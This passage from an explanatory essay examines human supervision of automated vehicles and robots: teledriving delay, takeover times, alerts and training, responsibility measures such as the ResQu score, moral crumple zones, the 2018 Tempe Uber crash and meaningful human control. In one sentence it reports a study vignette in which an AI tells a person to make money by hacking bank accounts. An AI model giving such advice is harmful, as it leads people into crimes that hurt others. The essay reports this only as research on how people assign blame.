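More recent experiments broadly agree. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, had 29 students drive through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles to overtake. Driving and workload were not significantly worse with a delay of 150 ms than with 50 ms, but with only 29 people, a small increase in danger could easily go undetected. Some of the same researchers had earlier found more sharp steering on intercity roads at 150 ms than at 50 ms, and a larger increase at 250 ms.

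Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays by adding 100 or 300 ms to their system's 413 ms. Their 25 participants took over in situations such as a blocked highway, a broken traffic signal and a box rolling into the road. With the longer delay, they changed steering direction more often, which suggests they made more corrections. The crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but crashes were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from a 31% drop to a rate more than seven times as high.

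A predictive display can help by drawing the vehicle where it should be now instead of where the delayed video shows it. In an experiment by Brudnak that Musicant and colleagues describe, a 500 ms delay increased drivers' deviation from their path by 148%. The display reduced that deviation by 35%, to about 60% above the level with no delay. In Musicant and colleagues' own experiment, the display made no measurable difference at 150 ms, perhaps because there was little to correct. The display predicts only the vehicle's own position, so it doesn't help with a pedestrian who steps out during the delay.

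### Why a stopped car can usually wait

A stopped car doesn't move while a message travels, so network delay matters little. If a remote agent needs 20 seconds to look at the video and answer, raising the delay from 150 to 250 ms in each direction lengthens the wait from 20.3 to 20.5 seconds, a difference that neither the passenger nor anyone else on the road would notice.

An agent's answer may no longer be true by the time the car acts on it. An empty bag in the road will still be empty 20 seconds later, but a gap in traffic won't last. An oncoming car at 15 m/s moves 7.5 m in half a second and 300 m in the 20 seconds the agent took to answer. An agent can therefore safely tell a stopped car that it may cross the center line to pass a broken-down truck, as long as the driving system chooses when to pull out.

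*Guiding, not Driving* (2025) applies this idea to remote operators' controls. The researchers expect latency to remain a bottleneck for the foreseeable future, so their interface lets operators give a vehicle commands without steering it.

Some stopped cars need help immediately, such as one on a railroad crossing or in front of an ambulance. Even then, the wait for a free agent is likely to matter far more than the network delay. The emergency dispatchers who called Waymo during the San Francisco blackout were on hold for minutes.

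### Remedies and their measured effects

Zhang and colleagues compared takeover times under pairs of conditions, which gives a rough idea of what different remedies could achieve. The last column converts their averages to distance at 10 m/s.

| Condition | Change in takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or vibration alert instead of a visual one | −1.41 s | −14 m |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −10 m |
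| Alert instead of no alert | −0.58 s | −6 m |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s | −5 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | +12 m |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +13 m |

The results for sound and vibration, anticipation, and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies. All of them concern drivers in the car, so they may not apply exactly to a supervisor at a desk.

Still, replacing a silent flashing icon with a sound is easy and saves more distance than removing the whole network delay. Touch can also work. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, gave 18 people a vest that vibrated on the side from which a hazard was approaching. Up to three simulated cars or drones closed in at 15 m/s from about 50 m away, leaving a little over three seconds. Participants rated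 their situation awareness higher with the vest, with or without screens, than with screens alone, and their workload didn't increase. They found drones harder to monitor than cars.

These were the participants' own ratings, which tend to reflect confidence more than accuracy. The simulator also had perfect information about the hazards. A real vest could warn only of hazards that the robot had detected, and the robot should already be braking if it has detected a car heading toward it.

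Alerts can also make people less likely to act. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, the border around a vehicle's video usually turned amber after the vehicle had stood still for 10 seconds. Without this alert, participants intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't, although the researchers had expected them to miss more problems. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border reassured people that the vehicle had detected the delay. That reassurance reduces unnecessary interventions, but it could leave a stuck vehicle waiting longer.

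Earlier warnings give people more time to take over, but people also take longer to do it. Drivers with a larger time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average, and an earlier review found that takeover quality improved with more time. A robot can warn early only if it detects the problem early. At 10 m/s, a 10-second warning requires detecting the problem 100 m ahead.

Attention monitoring uses cameras or other sensors to detect when a supervisor is drowsy or looking away. The harm from using a handheld device suggests how much monitoring might help, but it doesn't measure what the cameras achieve. SAFER, a Swedish traffic safety center, ran a pre-study on adapting such systems from cars to remote operators, mainly to identify their potential and their gaps. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues propose using heart signals to detect overload before driving suffers. Their results support this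 only weakly, because they report that heart rate and the time between beats both rose with delay, when one should fall as the other rises. Monitoring staff this closely also raises privacy problems.

There is better evidence that practice helps. Drivers were a full second faster on their second takeover, although this may be partly because they expected another test in the same experiment. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) found that remote drivers on real streets in Las Vegas braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. She thought operators of the most successful automation might need the most training, since they get the least practice on the job.

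The evidence for shorter shifts comes mainly from the vigilance experiments, but more frequent handovers take up staff time. If supervisors changed places every 30 minutes but needed 15 minutes to understand what the robots were doing, each half hour of watching would take 45 minutes of paid time. Rotation therefore makes more sense for someone watching one simple route than for someone following a complicated situation.

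Planted test events could show how often supervisors miss a hazard, but a few tests give only a rough estimate. If a supervisor misses two of 20, the best estimate of the miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 32%. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. It would be safer to run the tests on recorded video while someone else watches the live robot, and to tell supervisors afterwards which events were tests.

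None of these remedies would save the child 15 m ahead of the shuttle. Even if a sound alert cut the supervisor's response time from 2.7 seconds to 1.3, the shuttle would travel 16 m before it began to brake. To stop within 15 m after the full three-second delay, the shuttle could go no faster than about 4.4 m/s (10 mph). With automatic brakes that respond in 0.2 seconds, it could go up to 11.3 m/s (25 mph) and still stop within that distance.

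Designers can therefore slow the robot down, or have it stop by itself and then call the supervisor. With the second option, the supervisor decides what to do about a stationary vehicle instead of responding to an emergency, but the robot will sometimes stop needlessly or in a bad place. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the system.

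## Measuring the human share in an outcome

A supervisor can have plenty of time and the final say and still add nothing to a decision, for example by approving every crossing the software proposes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to quantify the person's contribution. The score measures causal responsibility using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory.

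### Entropy and the ResQu score

Entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time falls in between:

H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The ResQu score is the fraction of the uncertainty about an action that remains once the automation's part is known:

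score = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the robot carries out. For a delivery robot, it covers whether the robot crossed the road, but not whether anyone got hurt. Y is everything the automation contributed, including its measurements, analysis and recommendation. The bar means "given" (Douer and Meyer print a slash). The score is 0 if Y leaves no doubt about Z, and 1 if Y doesn't help to predict Z at all. Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person because their model includes no other source, such as a faulty connection.

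Suppose the robot's software recommends "go" half the time and "stop" the other half, and a supervisor makes the final choice. If the supervisor always follows the recommendation, the robot goes half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. But the recommendation completely determines what the robot does, so H(Z|Y) and the score are both 0.

Suppose the supervisor reverses 10% of the "go" recommendations and 10% of the "stop" recommendations at random. The robot still goes half the time, so H(Z) is still 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 90% chance that the robot will follow it, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, the same as for the bent coin. The supervisor changed 10% of the decisions, but the score is 0.47 / 1 = 0.47, so the score is not the percentage of decisions changed.

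### Approval, contradiction and chance

A score of 0 reasonably describes approval as a formality, since the robot would behave the same way with nobody at the screen. But a supervisor who studies every picture and agrees each time because the software is right also scores 0. A company can't distinguish this supervisor from one who approves without looking by checking logs of their choices. It would have to see what each does when the software is wrong.

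The measure does worse with a supervisor who always does the opposite of the advice. The recommendation still predicts the action perfectly, so H(Z|Y) and the score are both 0, even though the supervisor has changed every decision. Someone who ignores the software and tosses a coin scores 1. The score therefore measures how independent the actions are of the automation, not how much the person changed them. Douer and Meyer's examples avoid this problem by assuming a rational person and automation that is right more often than not.

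The score also doesn't measure what is at stake. Suppose a supervisor reverses only one recommendation in 1,000, each time preventing a collision. If these reversals are spread evenly over "go" and "stop", the score is about 0.01, compared with 0.47 for the supervisor who reverses 10% at random. A company that used the score as a target could raise it by telling its staff to disagree more often.

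### Predicted, measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer used the model to predict how much a rational person should rely on a machine. In their example, a weapon system classifies objects as targets or harmless lookalikes, and a human makes the final choice. The human and the machine each have a sensitivity, which is how well they can tell the two kinds of object apart. When the machine's sensitivity was more than double the human's, the human share fell below 20%, and at more than triple it was close to 0. A rational person with poor information should mostly follow a better-informed machine, so giving the person the final choice doesn't guarantee a large share in the outcome.

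In this model, a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same score because both see the same information and can choose the same actions. That result depends on leaving out time, since a distracted human on the loop may miss the moment to stop a robot.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on students at Tel Aviv University. (The paper misprints the numerator in one version of the formula. It should be H(X,Y) − H(Y), as in the original, with X as the person's choice.) In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors, judging from the height of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed a classification system's verdict.

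Forty percent of the items were defective. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Half the students had an easy version of the task, in which intact and defective items overlapped little in height, and the other half had a hard version. Each student did 100 trials with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly practice.

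The predicted share in the table is what a perfectly rational student would have, and the measured share comes from what the students did. The felt share is their average rating of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
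| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest departure came from students who had the hard task and the accurate system. They should have followed the colored square nearly every time, but they overestimated their own ability and kept overruling it. Their decisions were worse than the system's alone, so in this case a larger human share meant more mistakes.

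Students' sense of their own share followed the same order as the predictions, but it depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. The ratings can't be read as percentages, so the experiment can't show whether a student who took a 46% share felt it was 46%.

In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One system issued warnings much more readily, catching 99.6% of the defective items but also flagging 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted that the students' share would rise from 12% with the ordinary system to 73% with the warning-prone one. The measured share rose from 43% to 85%, and the felt share from 2.3 to 4.2. Students also rated the warning-prone system as much less capable. A robot that raises too many false alarms could have the same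 effect on its supervisor, who may then stop relying on the alarms.

Douer and Meyer report that the felt and measured shares in this experiment were identical after rescaling. This shows only that both shares changed in the same direction, because with just two conditions, standardizing each pair of averages makes them match whenever both go up or both go down.

### How other people judge the operator

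Bosses and bystanders may see the person's share very differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy, where the control-room operator receives alerts that a milk tank is empty and needs cleaning. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and cleaning a tank that still holds milk ruins the milk. The average loss is about 5,040 shekels, compared with a cost of 750 for climbing up to check a tank that turns out to be empty.

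Operators estimated that 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, there is still a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty. In that case, cleaning the tank has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, while checking it costs about 748. The operator should therefore always obey the alert, which gives a ResQu score of 0.

The team asked five people at the dairy about a worker who obeyed a false alert and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the worker had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held the worker fully responsible. When the loss was 2,000 shekels and the alert more plausible, these three held the worker only partly responsible. The team calls the answers anecdotal, because five people can't establish a general tendency.

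The managers also argued that the operator in the story could have called the shift supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. The calculation allowed only two choices, cleaning the tank or climbing up to check it. By the dairy's figures, calling about every suspicious alert would pay off only if a call cost less than about 11 shekels, but a quick call might well cost less.

A larger body of data is consistent with the findings from the dairy managers. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a case in which an AI told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person did so. They gave the person an average causal rating of 83 and the AI 57. The person could have refused, and the ResQu score leaves out facts of this kind.

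### When one choice is decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. If A is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before A became decisive. If A is not a cause, its degree is 0.

The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five others would have to switch before any one voter could change the result alone, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

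The degrees don't have to add up to 1, since six voters can each have a degree of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that they don't behave like probabilities. They can also change with how someone models the event. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Suzy's degree is 1/2 in a simple model that records only who threw. It is 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, provided it allows a hypothetical case in which Billy throws and misses. An investigator might therefore be able to get a particular answer by choosing the model.

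Douer and Meyer object that this measure is deterministic and applies to one known set of actions, so a designer can't use it to predict a person's average share. They add that people and machines usually do connected parts of a job, unlike voters, who are interchangeable. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the first objection by measuring how much each party raises the probability of the outcome. It divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what a party adds to every possible group of the others.

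### Both measures on one crossing

Suppose a delivery robot's software signals "go" half the time, and the robot crosses the street only if its supervisor also signals "go". One day both do, and a car hits the robot.

If the supervisor always says "go", the ResQu score is 0, because the software alone determines when the robot crosses. But the supervisor's degree of responsibility for a crossing, as Chockler and Halpern define it, is 1, because the robot would have stayed at the curb if the supervisor had said "stop". The software's degree is also 1.

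A more independent supervisor might say "go" half the time, regardless of the software's output. The robot then crosses a quarter of the time, so H(Z) is 0.81 bits. If the software outputs "stop", the robot doesn't cross, and if it outputs "go", the supervisor decides, so H(Z|Y) averages 0.5 bits. The score is 0.5 / 0.81 ≈ 0.62.

The table also covers a different rule, under which a single "go" from either party is enough.

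| Rule for crossing | Supervisor | ResQu score | Supervisor's degree when both said "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must say "go" | Always says "go" | 0 | 1 |
| Both must say "go" | Decides independently | 0.62 | 1 |
| One "go" is enough | Always says "go" | Undefined | 1/2 |
| One "go" is enough | Decides independently | 0.62 | 1/2 |

The score is undefined when the robot always crosses, because there is no uncertainty to divide. The independent supervisor has the same ResQu score under both rules, although only the first rule lets them keep the robot at the curb when the software's output is "go". Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility reflects that difference, but it is the same for a careful supervisor and one who approves everything.

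The ResQu score is more useful to a company choosing between designs because it shows whether supervisors' choices vary independently of the software. An investigator who wants to know whether a supervisor could have prevented a particular crossing needs the other measure.

### What the numbers leave out

The ResQu score assumes that the person, the machine and the surroundings behave in a stable way. That assumption fails if a supervisor gets tired or starts approving out of habit, or if the robot's software changes every month. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score over time to see whether it settles. The calculation also requires known probabilities, which are hard to get for rare events. If a supervisor has never faced a wrong recommendation about a school bus, the logs contain no record of how they respond to one.

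An average over many decisions can't be applied to a single accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for single events. One compares how much the person's own observations and the machine's information each contributed to the best available estimate of the situation. The other rates how reasonable the person's choice was at the time.

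In their example, a system's warning alone implies a 72% chance of danger, while the person's own observation alone implies 1%. Combining the two gives 8%, much closer to the person's estimate, so the person's share of the information is 79%. The person ignores the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. The choice still gets the top rating for reasonableness, because the available evidence made the danger unlikely. To calculate this for the Austin agent's wrong "No", investigators would first have to establish what the agent could see.

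The reasonableness rating has a technical flaw: it depends on the units of the payoffs. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the slightly worse of two options is rated 78%. Expressing the same payoffs in a currency worth a tenth as much would make every number ten times as large and lower the rating to about 9%.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure based on how much one party restricts another's safe movements. Unlike the ResQu score and Chockler and Halpern's degree, it follows a movement from moment to moment. Suppose 80% of a pedestrian's possible movements are safe if a robot waits, but only 20% if it cuts across. The robot's score is then (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75.

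The measure requires deciding what the robot should normally have done. If people expect it to cut across, it scores 0. The measure also fails when two robots close in on a person from opposite sides and either alone would hit the person. Each scores 0, because the person would have no safe movement even if one of them had behaved normally. In a simple model of the same event, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each robot 1/2.

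These numbers don't determine who is to blame. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter to moral judgment. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) criticizes methods that assign more blame to whoever contributes more. In its own scheme, responsibility depends partly on whether the AI asked for help. A person who was asked and still got the answer wrong is responsible, but if the AI didn't ask, responsibility falls on the AI and whoever designed the rule for asking. This could be harsh on a supervisor who relied on a frozen picture when answering a help request.

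Chockler and Halpern define a "degree of blame" as the degree of responsibility that a person could have expected, before acting, to bear for the outcome. If a supervisor thinks there is a 2% chance that a parked van is hiding an oncoming car, and approves the crossing anyway, their degree of blame for a collision is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. But if the company had warned its staff that vans at that corner hide a car 30% of the time, a lawyer could argue that the right figure is 0.3.

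## Blame, control and responsibility gaps

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what a person could have expected before acting. Perhaps nobody could have expected the harm that some robots cause. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the idea that blame requires control. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the user has control because the operating manual describes how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

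Some machines keep learning while they work. In one of Matthias's examples, a rover on Mars stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this information to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not send it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, since the rover based its bad choice on pictures it took after landing. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child.

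Engineers can't inspect a neural network to see what it has learned or failed to learn. They can test it, but a machine that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did in the test, and one that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. Matthias doesn't think statistics solve the problem either, because a manufacturer may know that 97% of its elevators run close to their best but not be able to predict what a particular one will do on a given morning.

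Matthias argues that adding a human supervisor doesn't restore control when the machine has better information than the person or acts too fast for them. He adds that if an expert could check every decision, nobody would need the machine. With such machines, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control to deserve blame. Society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

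The argument is weaker for a robot whose software changes only when the company releases a new version, because engineers can test each version at length before anyone relies on it. The argument applies better to a robot that stores every correction it receives, like the one Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues tested in simulation.

### Is there really nobody to blame?

A manufacturer can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular accident. The company that sells the robot dog can't know which child it will hit, but it can expect a toy that tries out new ways of running indoors to hit someone eventually, so selling it without a speed limit would be careless. According to the 2026 conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync*, Köhler and colleagues argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer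 may be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings, but he considers this a different question from who is responsible for what the elevator did.

Some harms still happen despite reasonable care. Suppose a delivery company limits its robots to walking pace, tests them thoroughly and tells the city to expect one minor injury per million crossings. When an injury happens, perhaps nobody has done anything wrong. This can also happen with machines that don't learn. Matthias himself describes a rover that a technician drives by remote control and loses in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. If learning machines only add more accidents of this kind, the gap is familiar, though an injured pedestrian may want more than financial compensation.

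Another reply is that someone can take on responsibility in advance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose this for AI agents, which carry out long tasks without asking permission at every step. A person sets the agent's rules and limits beforehand, including when it must call for help, and revises them after seeing what it did. That person is answerable for the results even if they are not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. By the same reasoning, the manager who chose the delivery robot's crossings would owe the injured pedestrian an explanation even if the choice was sensible.

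Someone can be answerable without being blameworthy, though, so Matthias could say that the gap in blame remains. The proposal also depends on the answerable person having a real opportunity to take precautions. Otherwise a company could pay a junior employee to sign for robots that the employee has no power to change.

In separate work, Kiener has argued that AI produces an abundance of responsible parties rather than a responsibility gap. A single robot accident can involve the engineers who trained the software, the managers who approved the route, the supervisor on duty and the city that issued the permit. As with Chockler and Halpern's voters, one party's responsibility does not have to reduce another's. But each party can point to the others, and the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the accident.

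### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though in Elish's use the person protects the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, so the operators relied on a tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed it "primarily on human error".

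Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and one of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. When the nose was so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid, the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall. Airbus had begun replacing sensors of this type because of icing but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

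Elish agrees that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but she objects that public accounts concentrated on them and neglected the people who designed and managed the systems. She contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicized accident. Her cases make the pattern plausible but can't show how common it is.

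### The crash in Tempe

Elish opens her paper with the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the first US death involving a self-driving vehicle. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which appeared after her paper. On the night of March 18, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. It hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

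| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognizes an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
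| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |
| Impact, at 39 mph | – | Brakes 0.7 s later |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, because it trained its operators to deal with them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

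Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. If the car then could not avoid a crash within its braking limit, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's automatic brakes to switch off whenever Uber's driving system was on. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system's command to follow. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the woman's movements, its automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

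The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator could have stopped the car in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site.

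That is less than the 2.72-second average in Zhang and colleagues' takeover data. But an operator who was already watching, with a foot over the brake as Uber required, should react faster than a driver returning from another task. Later braking might also have been enough, because in the simulations Volvo's brakes came on only 1.4 seconds before impact and usually slowed the car enough for the woman to get past.

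Uber had nobody whose only job was to manage the safety of its road tests. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew in each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

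The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian, who crossed the road while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign blame or liability.

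In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That November, prosecutors still hadn't decided whether to charge the operator (Arizona Public Radio, 2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offense, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Does Tempe fit Elish's description?

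Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" but did not rule out charges against the operator. The operator was the only person the courts punished. Uber had made her the last safeguard, a job people do badly even when they try, and then removed both the colleague beside her and the car's backup brakes. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

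But Elish's term is for people with limited control, and this operator had a brake pedal, a clear view and a few seconds to act. She was streaming a show, against a company rule, and had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, so her case also differs from losing concentration after hours of dull work. When Elish wrote, it was still unclear whether the operator had been looking at her phone or at the car's tablet.

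The crash also damaged the technology's reputation. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. After the NTSB's board meeting the following year, the trade publication METRO Magazine ran the headline *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019).

Both the operator and Uber seem to deserve blame. Uber had caught 18 operators with phones, so it could foresee that others would use them. That makes its lack of checks worse but doesn't excuse the operator. Elish's argument is stronger about the punishment than about the blame, since the criminal penalty fell entirely on the operator. The Tempe crash is also a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap, because the software's failures came largely from choices that Uber's engineers made and could have made differently.

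### Meaningful human control

The Tempe operator could have stopped the car, but a remote supervisor may have a title and a screen and still be unable to prevent much. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Let Me Take Over* that a person who is present may still lack the information to decide well, or may control only some of the parts that matter.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a stricter test in 2018. They called it "meaningful human control", a phrase from earlier debates about autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, they based it on Fischer and Ravizza's theory that responsible people act through a process that responds to reasons and that they own. Matthias also took his idea of control from Fischer and Ravizza, but he concentrated on whether the people involved could predict what the machine would do. Santoni de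 Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for the whole system of people and machines:

- **Tracking:** the system's behavior varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If the reasons were different, the system would act differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. Methnani and colleagues add that this person must be aware of the responsibility and accept it.

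The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin shows how a remote supervisor can weaken tracking, because a robot can do what a human tells it and still fail to track the reason that matters. When the car first stopped, its behavior matched the reason to wait, which was that children might cross the road. After the remote agent wrongly answered "No", the car's movement depended on that answer instead of the bus's signals.

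Tracing can lead to the agent only if the agent knows how the car uses a "No" and has a picture good enough to answer from. Otherwise it might lead to an engineer who designed the question and knows how often agents answer it wrongly. If the engineer understands only the software and the agent understands only the picture, perhaps nobody meets the condition. The condition can also be met when nobody is watching, for example when an engineer who understands a delivery robot's limits restricts it to crossings with signals.

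One objection is that the original conditions don't specify whose reasons count. A late passenger wants the robotaxi to hurry, a pedestrian wants it to slow down, and the company wants it free for the next ride. Baum and colleagues note this gap and use a later distinction between reasons close to an action, such as yielding to a pedestrian now, and more distant ones, such as a plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. A car may handle every pedestrian well and still fail to follow the passenger's plan. The distinction helps describe such failures, but it doesn't settle whose plan should take priority.

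Another objection is that meaningful human control is too vague. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticized it as subjective. Engineers can't test whether a car tracks "the relevant reasons" until someone turns them into a list of specific cues, such as flashing lights, extended stop arms and children near the curb. Any list will leave something out, as Uber's software left out people who cross away from a crosswalk.

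The tracing condition may also be too easy to satisfy, because it requires only one suitable person. Uber had trained the Tempe operator in the system's limits, so an investigator could trace the crash to her and stop there. Using the condition this way would help create a moral crumple zone.

Methnani and colleagues recommend variable autonomy, which would give a supervisor more power to act on relevant reasons. It does not give the supervisor more time, and operators in Chiou and colleagues' study ended up in conflict with their robot over control.

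### How people assign blame

Even if philosophers agree on who deserves blame, other people may blame someone else. *In the loop, out of sync* tested this in experiments with 780 people, who read short stories in which a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

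In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, with the nurse in, on or out of the loop. Each party's rating was almost the same whether the nurse had to authorize the AI's decision (in the loop) or only intervened when necessary (on the loop). When the AI ran without human involvement (out of the loop), the ratings differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse and more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board. The AI's rating stayed about the same in all three versions.

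Whether a human approves or only watches matters a great deal for safety, but these participants seem to have cared mainly about whether a human had a role at all.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when it didn't. This effect, described in the abstract as pronounced, explained only about 2% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board, which is small by the usual standards. The nurse's rating did not change reliably.

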